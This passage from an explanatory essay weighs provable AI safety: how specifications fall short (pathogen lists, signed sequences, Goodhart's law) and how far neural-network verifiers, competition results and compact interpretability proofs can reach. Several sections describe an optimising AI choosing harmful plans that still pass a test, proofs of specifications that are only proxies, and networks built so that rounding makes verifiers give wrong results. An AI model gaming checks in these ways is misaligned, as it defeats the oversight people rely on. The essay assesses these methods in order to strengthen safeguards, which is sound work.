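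A narrower rule forbids the machine from making anything on a list of known pathogens. If the rule covers only exact matches, the proof is about comparing strings of letters, and a programmer could write it today. But a sequence of 10,000 letters has 30,000 variants that differ from it in one letter and about 450 million that differ in two. An exact-match rule allows all of them, although many would behave just like the original. The rule could instead block anything sufficiently similar to a listed sequence, but it would also block some harmless relatives. It would still allow pathogens that resemble nothing on the list and, unless the machine keeps a record of earlier orders, dangerous sequences ordered in pieces.

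Omohundro's own proposal was that the machine should make only sequences that carry a digital signature from an authority. The signature might come from a government database of safe sequences or from a committee that oversees new research. The machine then has to check a mathematical relation between the sequence, the signature and the authority's public key, and it needs no biology at all. (Making sure that nobody can bypass the check is a problem for secure hardware.)

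| Rule | What the proof must cover | A new sequence that nobody has assessed | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing harmful to humans | Every effect on human bodies | The machine must predict its effects | Harm to crops and animals |
| Nothing on a list | A comparison with known sequences | The machine makes it | New pathogens and, with exact matching, altered ones |
| Only signed sequences | The check of the signature | The machine refuses it | Mistakes by the authority, and stolen keys |

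The signature rule is as easy to prove as the list rule. Unlike the list rule, it refuses whatever nobody has approved, so it delays harmless research. The committee must still judge whether each sequence is safe, and its members may be wrong or corrupt. The theorem would show that the machine makes only what the authority has signed. That would be a large improvement on machines that will make smallpox for anyone, but it would not show that a signed sequence is safe.

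### Harm to systems nobody has listed

The broad rule fails even when biology is not involved. A commenter on Dickson's critique, who supports writing code with proofs attached, gave a software example. Somewhere on the internet, a server runs an old version of the database program MySQL with an undiscovered bug, which a particular sequence of ordinary, permitted requests will trigger. The commenter asked how anyone could specify, let alone prove, that a new program never sends that sequence.

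Programmers can prove that a program withstands every possible input because they have its code and can work through what it does with each class of input. To prove that the program harms no other system, they would have to account for every system it might contact, and they don't have the code of those systems.

Requiring the program to be harmless to every conceivable system doesn't solve the problem either. For any message *m*, one can imagine a server that deletes all its data when it receives *m*, so a program that meets this requirement can't send *m*. Since *m* could be any message, only a program that sends nothing meets the requirement.

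This limits what can be achieved with the most demanding approach to world models that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, which uses no world model and requires the specification to hold in all possible worlds. The approach suits requirements on a program's own output, such as never transmitting a secret key. But under this approach, a program required never to cause damage elsewhere could not do anything.

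A useful proof has to restrict the other systems. Programmers can analyse the program together with a particular server, or they can assume that every server tolerates any message that follows the protocol's published rules and prove that the program sends only such messages. The old MySQL server violates that assumption, so it loses its data even though the theorem is still true. Protecting the server is then a separate task for its owner. Omohundro's plan divides the work this way, aiming to make each piece of infrastructure resistant to attack instead of proving that every program in the world is harmless.

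The commenter thought that biology would be much harder than software. With software, people can at least know the environment to the last bit and, once they find a bug, reproduce it exactly. Synthetic DNA operates in the human body, which is like an unknown server.

### How much of safety a specification covers

Dalrymple and colleagues place specifications on a scale from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would provide if implemented successfully. The right-hand column below applies each level to a robot that helps an elderly person at home.

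| Level | Specification | For the home robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The robot has no safety requirement |
| 1 | Human judges rate the system by intuition | People watch the robot and score its behaviour |
| 2 | A text in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | A language model applies the rule "do not hurt anyone" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | The arm never moves faster than 0.25 metres per second |
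| 4 | Formal logic in which neural networks supply some of the concepts | The gripper never closes on anything that a network classifies as a person |
| 5 | Formal rules that AI writes in parts and humans audit | AI drafts several hundred rules and people check every one |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | The rules define injury and cover every way the robot could cause it |
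| 7 | A complete account of what humans might want in all contexts | The rules also settle when the robot should let its owner take a risk |

The conveyor-belt condition, the pathogen list and the signature rule are all at level 3. Engineers routinely use specifications like these when designing automatic controllers, for example to keep a drone inside a permitted region. The reader's premise is about levels 6 and 7 and doesn't apply to guarantees at level 3. A guarantee of safety in the ordinary sense would need a specification at level 6 or 7, and nobody has written one for a system that acts freely in the world.

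At Level 4, a programmer writes the rule in logic and trains a network to recognise people, which seems to let the rule use a broad concept without defining it. The theorem then covers whatever the network classifies as a person. If the network mistakes someone under a blanket for a cushion, the gripper can close on them without violating the specification. This moves the uncertainty into the network, whose error rate engineers can at least measure.

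Learning what people value is also difficult because behaviour rarely reveals a unique answer. Suppose a woman always takes the stairs at her office. She may enjoy the exercise, or she may be afraid of lifts. Both explanations fit her behaviour, but they imply different actions for a robot helping her after she breaks her leg. Dalrymple and colleagues cite results showing that, for most sources of data, this ambiguity remains even with infinite data. The inferred values also depend heavily on what the designer assumes about how people's choices reflect their preferences. A proposed remedy, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, treats the person and the machine as players with the same goal, which only the person knows. The machine then does best by asking and by accepting correction, but its designers must still model how the person's behaviour relates to the goal.

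A conservative predicate, which is a condition sufficient for safety but not necessary for it, avoids more of the difficulty. People choose a set *C* smaller than *K*, show that everything in *C* is safe, and prove that the system stays in *C*, so they never need to find the boundary of *K*. Two people who disagree about whether a robot may ever take hold of someone's arm can still agree that it is safe while it sits still in an empty room. They can also require the robot to satisfy several disputed definitions at once, which works if at least one of them is good enough by itself.

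This is the best answer to the premise, because people only have to agree that some set *C* is safe, not on a definition of safety. But restricting a system to *C* can make it less useful. A robot that stays in an empty room, for example, helps nobody. The more people want a system to do, the harder it is to find a set that permits the work and that everybody accepts as safe. Such a set is easy to find for a conveyor belt, but for an AI that gives medical, legal and political advice to millions of people, nobody has proposed one that would preserve much of the service.

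### Why a proxy fails under optimisation

When people cannot define a concept such as harm, they often use a proxy, something easier to measure that usually correlates with it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Suppose an AI considers a million plans, of which 1,000 are harmful. A test passes all the harmless plans and catches 99% of the harmful ones, so 10 harmful plans get through. If the AI picked at random from the plans that pass, it would have about a one in 100,000 chance of picking a harmful one. But AI systems search for the plan that scores best on some goal. Suppose that harmful plans tend to score higher because they take shortcuts that the harmless ones avoid. The best plan among those that pass is then very likely to be one of the 10 harmful ones, even though the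 test is as accurate as before.

A proof doesn't help if the specification is only a proxy for safety, because an AI can truthfully prove that an unsafe plan meets it. Similarly, if the rules for building bridges omit wind, few honest designs will be badly vulnerable to it, but a designer who wants the bridge to collapse can look for a vulnerable design and attach a valid certificate that it obeys the rules.

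The law applies to proxies that merely correlate with safety. If a predicate is sufficient for safety, a system cannot find an unsafe state that satisfies it, however hard it searches, unless the model is wrong, as it is for the conveyor belt when a motor coasts. This is a strong reason to prefer conservative predicates to accurate but imperfect ones when the system being checked is a capable optimiser.

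Dalrymple and colleagues reduce the pressure to restrict people by also requiring specifications to be bounded, so that a system can satisfy one completely. Once the probability of a collision is below the agreed limit, lowering it further does not improve the system's score. By contrast, a system told to make people as safe as possible could always score a little higher by restricting them a little more.

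### When AI writes the specification

Dalrymple and colleagues expect advances in AI to make specifications easier to produce. AI systems could suggest requirements, criticise those that people have written, and look for cases in which two versions of a specification give different answers. But while a proof checker can reject an AI's wrong proofs, it cannot detect a wrong specification, because it has no access to what people meant by the original sentence.

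Suppose the owner of the conveyor belt asks that both motors stop within a second whenever the emergency button is down. A language model translates this into logic but uses 2 to represent a pressed button, while the button's value in the controller is always 0 or 1. The condition never applies, so every controller satisfies the translated requirement, including one that ignores the button. The AI finds a short proof, and the checker correctly accepts it.

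Small error rates matter when a specification is long. If a model has a 0.98 probability of translating each requirement faithfully, and the errors are independent, it has a probability of 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, of translating all 50 requirements in a specification faithfully. People make such mistakes too, and Fonseca and colleagues found bugs in human-written specifications.

One way to catch errors is to have a second model translate the formal version back into English and compare the result with the original. Dalrymple and colleagues propose training translation models with a similar round trip. They would also accept a formal statement as a good translation if an automatic prover can prove it and it helps to prove other statements, as the informal version did. In 2024 they judged that existing models were not yet good enough even to start this process.

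That second test makes sense for mathematics textbooks, where nearly every statement is true and the theorems depend on one another, so a mistranslation will often be unprovable or useless. Requirements for a machine don't have this structure, and the faulty version of the emergency-button rule was easier to prove than the correct one.

Searching for cases where drafts of a specification disagree seems more promising, because people are better at judging cases than at reading logic. For example, two drafts might require that the motors never pull against each other, one written about the commands and the other about the turning shafts. A search would find that they differ when a motor coasts after its command drops to 0, and the owner of the belt can see at once that she wants the second draft. But comparing drafts can't reveal something they all leave out, as every version of the specification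 at Thule might have left out the moon.

### Whether alignment avoids the problem

Dalrymple and colleagues answer complaints about specification by pointing out that most other approaches to AI safety also need one, or at least a formal statement of what the AI should optimise. For example, a developer who trains a model on human ratings fits a mathematical function to the ratings and then adjusts the model to score well on it. That function is a proxy for what people want, and it is as vulnerable to Goodhart's law as any hand-written rule.

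The reply weakens the reader's position, because if alignment depends on an equally uncertain account of what people want, the objection counts against both methods.

However, verification needs a more exact account of safety than training does. People recognise and avoid cruelty without being able to define it, and a trained model may acquire a similar ability from examples. Its developers can make it much safer by adding examples, even if the account of safety behind it remains vague and partly wrong. A theorem needs an explicit predicate for safety, and that predicate has to be right in every case the theorem covers. An error that would make a trained model only slightly worse can make a guarantee worthless, because an adversary needs to find only one case where the predicate doesn't match what was intended.

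So the reply shows that alignment has not solved the problem of saying what people want, but it gives no reason to think that verification can. Verification has an advantage where people can state the requirement exactly and agree on it, as with credentials, signatures and minimum distances. For requirements like "never give harmful advice", both methods rely on a learned or approximate idea of harm, and a proof about that idea adds little evidence that the idea is right.

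## Computing bounds on a neural network's behaviour

In step (b) of the objection, the reader claims that a guarantee requires predicting what complex neural networks will do. For a single network, researchers have turned this into an exact mathematical task. They choose a region of inputs and a set of allowed outputs, then try to prove that every input in the region gives an output in the set. The proof only has to establish limits that the outputs never cross, so it doesn't have to predict any particular output. Similarly, the energy argument limited the movement of the weight on the spring without tracking the weight's position.

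### Bounds for two neurons

A neural network consists of units called neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is relu(*z*), which equals *z* when *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. Training sets the fixed numbers and constants, which are called the network's parameters.

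Suppose a network has two neurons, an input *x* between −1 and 1, and an output *y* = relu(*x*) + relu(−*x*). An engineer wants to prove that *y* is always below 1.5. Because *y* is the absolute value of *x*, it ranges from 0 to 1, but the range of a large network's output is not so easy to find.

Interval arithmetic works through the network one operation at a time, keeping only the lowest and highest values each quantity could have. Here relu(*x*) and relu(−*x*) each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This range is sound because it includes every value the sum can take, but it is too loose to prove that *y* is below 1.5. The sum could reach 2 only if both neurons output 1 together, which would require *x* to be both 1 and −1.

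Splitting the inputs at *x* = 0 solves the problem. When *x* is between 0 and 1, relu(−*x*) is 0, so *y* lies between 0 and 1. When *x* is between −1 and 0, relu(*x*) is 0, so *y* again lies between 0 and 1. The two cases cover every input, so *y* never exceeds 1.

A better method, linear bound propagation, can prove the same thing without a split. For *x* between −1 and 1, relu(*x*) is never above the straight line (*x* + 1)/2, and relu(−*x*) is never above (1 − *x*)/2. Adding the two lines gives *y* ≤ 1, because the terms in *x* cancel. The method passes straight-line bounds from layer to layer instead of intervals, so it takes into account that both neurons depend on the same input.

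Straight-line bounds lose information too. If the output is changed to *y* = relu(*x* + 0.5) − 2relu(*x*), its true maximum is 0.5, at *x* = 0. The best upper line for relu(*x* + 0.5) is 0.75(*x* + 1), and relu(*x*) is never below *bx* for any *b* between 0 and 1, so *y* ≤ 0.75 + (0.75 − 2*b*)*x*. The best choice, *b* = 0.375, gives *y* ≤ 0.75. The engineer cannot prove from this that *y* is below 0.6. Splitting the input range at 0 makes the proof easy, because *y* equals 0.5 − *x* for positive *x* and relu(*x* + 0.5) for negative *x*, and neither exceeds 0.5.

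### Branch and bound

Most of the strongest verifiers combine bounding and splitting in a procedure called branch and bound:

1. Compute bounds on the output over the region. If they prove the property, this region is finished.
2. Otherwise, search the region for an input that violates the property. If the search finds one, the property is false.
3. Otherwise, split the region into two cases and return to step 1 with each of them.

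The verifier can split the range of an input, as above, or split on a neuron, with one case where relu passes its input on and another where it outputs 0. A neuron is undecided if both cases can happen in the current region. With *k* undecided neurons, there are up to 2*ᵏ* combinations of cases. Once every neuron is decided, the network is a linear formula in that region, and standard methods find its exact maximum there. So, leaving rounding errors aside, a verifier that splits on neurons always reaches a correct answer for a relu network, given enough time.

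Verification may take a very long time, because 300 undecided neurons can give up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations. The verifier usually has to examine far fewer cases, because many combinations cannot occur. In the first example, one of the four combinations is impossible because the two neurons can never both have a positive input. Good bounds also settle many cases while most of the neurons are still undecided.

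Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented an early verifier, *Reluplex*, which extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for systems of linear inequalities. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, it treats the input and output of each relu as separate variables, allows their values to temporarily violate the relu function, and corrects the violations as it goes. It splits on a neuron only when these corrections are not enough. This let it handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could.

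Its test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype uses 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Five inputs describe the aircraft's positions and movements, and five outputs score the possible turn advisories. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2025 edition of VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for verifiers, three programs each settled all 186 questions about these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. Faster hardware explains some of the improvement, but the algorithms have also changed a great deal.

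### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property of this kind is NP-complete. No known method solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

The NP-complete problem 3-SAT shows why verifying a neural network can be hard. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, such as "A or not B or C". A network can represent the list with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true. For the condition above, the network includes the neuron relu(*b* − *a* − *c*), which equals 1 when A and C are false and B is true, and 0 for every other choice of true and false. To rule out inputs like 0.5, it also includes relu(*a*) − relu(2*a* − 1)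 for each variable, which is 0 only when *a* is exactly 0 or 1. The conditions have a solution exactly when some input makes all these terms 0. A verifier that quickly answered every question about networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 100 networks that encode 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. Three of the seven competing programs solved all of them. NP-completeness concerns how the time needed to solve the worst cases grows with their size, so it doesn't show that any particular network is too hard to verify.

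One argument for using AI in verification is that proofs are much easier to check than to find. This argument is weaker for neural networks. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on a single input, but a proof that no counterexample exists may have to cover so many cases that it is too long to write down.

Better methods keep reducing the number of cases in practice. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues call formal verification "NP-complete and slow" in *Clip-and-Verify*, and aim to speed it up by cutting away parts of a region that cannot contain a violation. They report that the method more than halves the running time on one kind of problem about controller stability.

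### What verifiers can prove today

The competition shows most clearly what verifiers can do. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the verifier must prove the property or produce a counterexample. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that the 2026 competition had 3,618 problems about 553 networks, which ranged in size from about a hundred parameters to 138 million.

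The program α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, won in both years. It uses linear bound propagation with branch and bound, and runs on graphics processors. In the main part of the 2025 competition it solved 2,575 of 2,699 problems, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. That is 95%, but 1,080 of the problems concern very small networks. Results on some of the individual benchmarks varied more:

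| Task of the network | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Problems α,β-CROWN solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Classify sentences (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Classify small photographs into 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 129 of 200 |
| Classify photographs into 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 175 of 200 |
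| Classify small photographs with a vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 125 of 200 |
| Classify large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | At most 6 hours for all 18 | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN solved every problem about it. But some of these problems allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves nearly every neuron decided, and a wider region would leave more undecided. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and vision transformer benchmarks exclude problems that a simple method could already solve, so the shares in the table understate how often verification succeeds on these networks.

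Most of the image problems concern robustness. The verifier starts from one photograph that the network classifies correctly and tries to prove that the answer stays the same under any change within a small limit. For the vision transformers, each of the 3,072 numbers in an image may change by up to 1/255, which is one step of brightness. If every number can go down a step, stay the same or go up a step, the proof has to cover 3³⁰⁷² images, a number with 1,466 digits. A single proof can cover them all, though there are far too many to test. But there are 256³⁰⁷² possible images of this size, a number with 7,399 digits, so a proof about one photograph of a cat covers almost none of them. It also doesn't show that the network will recognise a cat in another photograph.

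AI can now help to write the verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to build Vibecheck in two months, and it came second of 13 programs in 2026. This supports the prediction that AI will speed up verification. But people have to trust Vibecheck, which is more complicated than the 300-line checker for MetaMath.

### When a verifier is wrong

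The competition's organisers subtract 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a correct one. They usually have no independent way to know the correct answer, so they discover a false claim of proof only if another program finds a valid counterexample.

One benchmark from 2025 tests for such errors with 50 problems, each containing a counterexample hidden where the usual search methods tend to miss it. If a verifier reports one of these properties as proved, the result probably comes from a fault in the verifier. NeuralSAT, which finished second overall, reported 12 as proved, and CORA, which finished fourth, reported 18. The winner found all 50 counterexamples.

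If verifiers wrote out their proofs, a proof checker could reject false claims like these. Kaulen and colleagues note that research on such proofs is growing, and that they would eventually like to require them. Until then, accepting a claim that a network "has been verified" usually means trusting a large program.

### Rounding errors

Even a correct proof may not apply to the network as it runs on a computer. Most verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a fixed number of digits.

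A common 32-bit number format keeps 24 binary digits, so 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216 because the exact answer needs a 25th digit. Suppose a network computes relu(*x* + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216. In exact arithmetic, this equals *x* for any positive *x*, so a verifier can correctly prove that the output is at least 0.5 whenever *x* is between 0.6 and 1. But when a computer runs the network in the 32-bit format, the first sum rounds to 16,777,216 for all these inputs, so the output is always 0.

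Few designers would use such large constants by accident, but an attacker might use them on purpose. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed how to construct networks that make a verifier give wrong results. Rounding can also invalidate proofs about ordinary networks. Jia and Rinard took a network that somebody else had trained and efficiently found inputs that violated robustness claims from a verifier meant to give exact answers.

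The size of the error also depends on the machine. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result, and computers don't all add in the same order. In 2025, the competition's organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one kind of hardware but not on another. For 2026, they fixed the software version and ran every counterexample on an ordinary processor. Ladner and colleagues say this makes the results repeatable but admit that it doesn't settle borderline cases for every implementation.

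An engineer can allow for rounding by leaving a margin, as with the three-second wait for the coasting motors. If rounding can never change the output by more than 0.001, a proof that the real-number output stays below 1.499 also proves that the computed output stays below 1.5. In the example with the large constant, the rounding error can reach 1, so the network correctly fails this test. The error bound must hold for every order in which the hardware might add the numbers. PyRAT, which came third in both competitions, accounts for rounding on ordinary processors, according to its developers. Floating-point error is a good reason to distrust many existing proofs, but it doesn't show that proofs about deployed networks are impossible.

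### Transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, a type of network that is harder to bound. In each layer, a transformer computes scores for how much each part of its input matters to every other part. A function called softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the network multiplies the weights by other quantities that also depend on the input. Softmax is curved, so unlike relu, it can't be split into a few cases that each have a linear formula.

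With two scores *s* and *t*, the first weight is e*ˢ*/(e*ˢ* + e*ᵗ*). If both scores lie between 0 and 1, the true range of this weight is about 0.27 to 0.73. Interval arithmetic gives a numerator between 1 and 2.72 and a denominator between 2 and 5.44, so it puts the weight between 0.18 and 1.36, although a weight can never exceed 1. Over many layers, such errors can make the final bounds useless. In this example, the weight reaches its extremes when one score is at its highest and the other at its lowest, so checking those two cases gives the exact range. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) proposes optimising softmax exactly to get tighter bounds for transformers.

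The vision transformers in the competition show how far this work has got. To make verification feasible, the designers reduced them to two or three layers with three attention heads each (each head computes one set of weights) and replaced a standard component with a simpler one. The two networks classify only about 60% and 62% of ordinary test images correctly. The designers kept only problems for which they had found no counterexample after restarting the search 1,000 times, which left 200. α,β-CROWN proved 125 of these within its time limit and found neither a proof nor a counterexample for the other 75.

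Frontier models are far larger. GPT-3, described by OpenAI in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 2.3 million times as many as the larger of these vision transformers and nearly 1,300 times as many as VGG-16. Kimi K2, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in 2025, has about a trillion. Most developers of the leading models don't publish parameter counts.

None of the networks in the competition writes text. The closest benchmark is safeNLP, which uses sentences that users might send to a chatbot, such as questions about whether it is human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a network with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons then classifies. The designers generated reworded versions of each sentence, drew the smallest box around their lists of numbers, and asked whether the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. It does for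 433 of the 1,080 boxes and fails somewhere in each of the other 647.

The proofs cover only the small network. A new wording could produce a list of numbers outside the box, because nobody has bounded what the language model does with new wordings. Some of the counterexamples may also be harmless, since a point in the box need not correspond to any real sentence. The designers suggest using such verified networks to screen inputs to a larger model. This is sensible, but a proof about the filter establishes little about how the larger model behaves.

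The region is also harder to choose for text than for images. Changing every pixel in a photograph of a cat by one step of brightness still leaves a photograph of a cat, so the right answer is the same throughout the region. But "take two tablets" and "take ten tablets" differ by only one word, and a model should treat them very differently. Researchers can list substitutions that preserve meaning, but the proof then covers only those substitutions.

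A language model also adds each word or part of a word it produces to its input and runs again, so one answer may take hundreds of runs. Bounds can grow quickly in such a loop. Suppose a controller halves an error *e* at each step by subtracting ½(relu(*e*) − relu(−*e*)). If *e* starts between −1 and 1, then after ten steps it lies within about 0.001 of zero. Interval arithmetic puts the correction between −½ and ½ and the new error between −1.5 and 1.5, because it ignores that the correction always has the same sign as the error. After ten steps, its bounds on the error are about −58 and 58. Verifiers for control systems use methods that track how the quantities are related, but the networks in those systems are tiny compared with a language model.

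Some researchers are therefore looking for other kinds of guarantee. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that work on certifying transformers has focused on robustness to small changes, and proposes bounding the probability that a language model produces a rare, unsafe output. Such a bound could be very useful to a developer, but it depends on the distribution of prompts, so it may not hold against an attacker, who chooses the prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) starts from the premise that current language models lack formal guarantees, and turns to automata theory, the study of simple abstract machines, to predict what particular types of transformer can and cannot do.

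Step (b) is therefore right about current methods for networks of this size, if it means that nobody can compute useful bounds on everything such a network does. It would be wrong as a claim about neural networks in general, and it may become wrong for larger ones. Verifying the aircraft networks took days at first and under two minutes eight years later, and some researchers hope to shorten proofs by using what they know about a network's learned structure. But the gap in size is still enormous, and networks simplified for verification are weak evidence about networks built only to perform well.

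### Outputs and outcomes

The robustness proofs are also limited to input-output properties, which relate the numbers entering a network to the numbers leaving it. Someone who asks whether a system is safe usually wants to know about an input-outcome property, which relates the situation the system faces to what then happens in the world. A faster verifier would not remove this limit.

For example, a proof might show that a network in a car classifies a stop sign correctly under every slight change to one photograph. The proof wouldn't show that the car will stop, which also depends on the brakes, the road and the software that receives the classification, or that stopping will prevent an accident, which also depends on the driver behind.

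Engineers can prove properties of outcomes, not just outputs, by adding a world model to the proof. The cersyve benchmark does this for simple control tasks with two to six quantities to track. It combines the controller, the equations of the system it controls and a safety certificate into a single network. The certificate is itself a network that marks out a set of safe states. The verifier must show that every state in this set obeys the safety constraint, and that a system starting anywhere in the set is still in it one step later. This is the same reasoning as in the conveyor-belt proof, with a trained network in place of a hand-written invariant. Because the proof needs only one step, it also avoids the problem of bounds widening over a long loop.

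These proofs cover the whole bounded state space, not just small regions around examples. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved the required property in six of the 12 problems and found counterexamples in the other six. The networks are small, with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, but these proofs come much closer to what people mean by safety than the proofs about VGG-16 do.

The proof then depends on the equations. Another benchmark, on the stability of a small drone, replaces the physical equations with a network trained to imitate the drone's motion. A third checks whether a network correctly estimates the distance to a vehicle ahead, using artificial camera images generated by a second network. Both safety claims therefore depend on how accurately the drone's motion and the camera images are imitated.

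A verifier of unlimited speed could check a chatbot's reply to every possible prompt up to a given length against any exact rule, such as a ban on printing a secret key. To check the rule "never give harmful advice", somebody would first have to specify which replies are harmful. The reply "take two tablets now" may be right for one patient and dangerous for another who typed the same prompt but took two an hour ago and didn't mention it. No set of allowed replies could distinguish between these patients, so even knowing everything the network would say would not be enough to determine whether it was safe.

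## Proofs and estimates that use an understanding of the network

The verifiers in the competition work through a network's operations without using any information about what the network has learned. Someone who understands how the network computes its outputs might be able to bound those outputs with much less work, as in the example of the two neurons that together compute an absolute value.

Omohundro and one of Dickson's commenters disagreed about whether limits on a large network's behavior can be found without simulating it. The commenter compared a brain-sized network to the three-body problem, in which three objects attract one another by gravity and small errors in the starting positions can ruin a long forecast. A network acting in a complicated world has far more than three interacting parts, so the commenter argued that no conceivable computer could simulate it far enough ahead.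 Omohundro replied that the energy of a weight on a spring shows how far it can move, without any simulation. The commenter doubted that learned cognition has such neat simplifications. The only one offered was that intelligent beings do what they think will further their goals, which predicts little unless one knows how the goals are represented.

For a network, the equivalent of the spring's energy would be a fact about the weights that people can check much faster than they could run the network on every input. This fact would have to imply a limit on the outputs tight enough to be useful, and the proof would have to account for any parts of the network it leaves out.

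### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues looked for such facts in very small transformers. They trained 151 of them to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters. On average, the models are correct on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

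The researchers first used mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside trained networks, to work out how the networks do this. The attention head gives each number a weight that grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by one. It then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. If the input is 12, 50, 49 and 3, the weight on 50 is about 3.4 times the weight on 49, and the other two weights are negligible, so the network answers 50.

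Next, they wrote programs that take a network's weights and compute a figure that its accuracy cannot fall below. A mathematical argument shows that each program gives a valid bound for every network of this design. The rest of the proof is a record of running the program on one particular network, so the researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in that run. They compared 102 strategies, including these:

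| Strategy | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Bound the parts separately, after regrouping them | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Bound the parts separately, without regrouping | 2 million | 34.9% |

The 34-million-operation proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. To show that the network is right about 50, 20, 30, 3, it is enough to show that it is right about simpler inputs such as 50, 20, 20, 3 and 50, 30, 30, 3.

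Shorter proofs bound parts of the network separately, so they have the same weakness as interval arithmetic. Suppose an output is the sum of two parts, and both depend on a quantity *y* that is either 0 or 1. The first part is 10*y*. The second is 10(1 − *y*), plus or minus up to 1 depending on other inputs. The lowest values of the two parts are 0 and −1, so bounding them separately shows only that the sum is at least −1. But moving the 10(1 − *y*) into the first part makes that part always 10 and leaves a remainder of at least −1, so the bound rises to 9, the true minimum. Regrouping like this doubled the guaranteed accuracy in the table with almost no extra computation. The researchers knew where to regroup because they knew which parts of the network barely vary.

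Some proofs also replaced a table of 64 × 64 attention scores with the product of two lists of 64 numbers. The closer a network's real table came to such a product, the better the bound tended to be. So these networks do have the simplifications the commenter asked about, and a more accurate account of them gives a better proof.

The bounds are still weak for safety purposes. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows almost 790,000 wrong answers, although the networks give about 13,000 on average, and an attacker needs only one. Gross and colleagues point out that their method can bound the average of any exactly defined score, but a bound on an average doesn't guarantee how the network handles a particular input unless it rules out every failure.

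### Errors without structure

The method worked poorly when the researchers tried to shorten the proofs further. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, each of which is close to a simple one. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the resulting guarantee of accuracy useless.

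Suppose, for example, that 10,000 errors each equal +0.01 or −0.01. Their total has a size of 100 if they all have the same sign, but typically only about 1 if their signs are unrelated. A proof has to allow for 100 unless someone proves that the errors mostly cancel, and the only way to do that may be to add up all 10,000, which is the work the proof was supposed to avoid. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors fail to build up across a network's layers.

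Later work has extended the approach. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks that add numbers as on a clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2. Earlier researchers had explained most of how such a network works but treated its layer of ReLU neurons as a black box. The paper shows how this layer approximates an integral and supports the explanation with a formal proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism, since a good explanation should lead to a short proof of a tight bound.

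*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses network verifiers to find circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. The verifier proves that the circuit agrees with the whole network throughout a region of inputs. In experiments on vision models, these circuits had much stronger guarantees than circuits found by standard methods. An engineer could then prove a property of the small circuit and apply it to the whole network, but only within that region. The verifier also has to handle the full network to prove that the two agree.

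### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the work on compact proofs and concluded from it that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the reason that it is so hard to prove that something has no structure. For instance, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though it seems likely because the digits have no apparent pattern.

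ARC wants to use that kind of reason. In a heuristic explanation, researchers assume that quantities are unrelated unless somebody has pointed out a relationship, and make a best guess on that basis. For the sum above, they would estimate a total error of around 1. Researchers may also explain a neuron that detects curves in images by pointing to an earlier curve detector that feeds into it. A proof would have to rule out a third neuron that cancels the signal, whereas in a heuristic explanation researchers can assume there isn't one and revise their answer if somebody finds it.

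ARC produced such an explanation for the networks that pick the largest of several numbers, and its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were. But an estimate of 99.9% could be too high without the calculation revealing the error, whereas a proved lower bound of 70% is weak but certain to be true.

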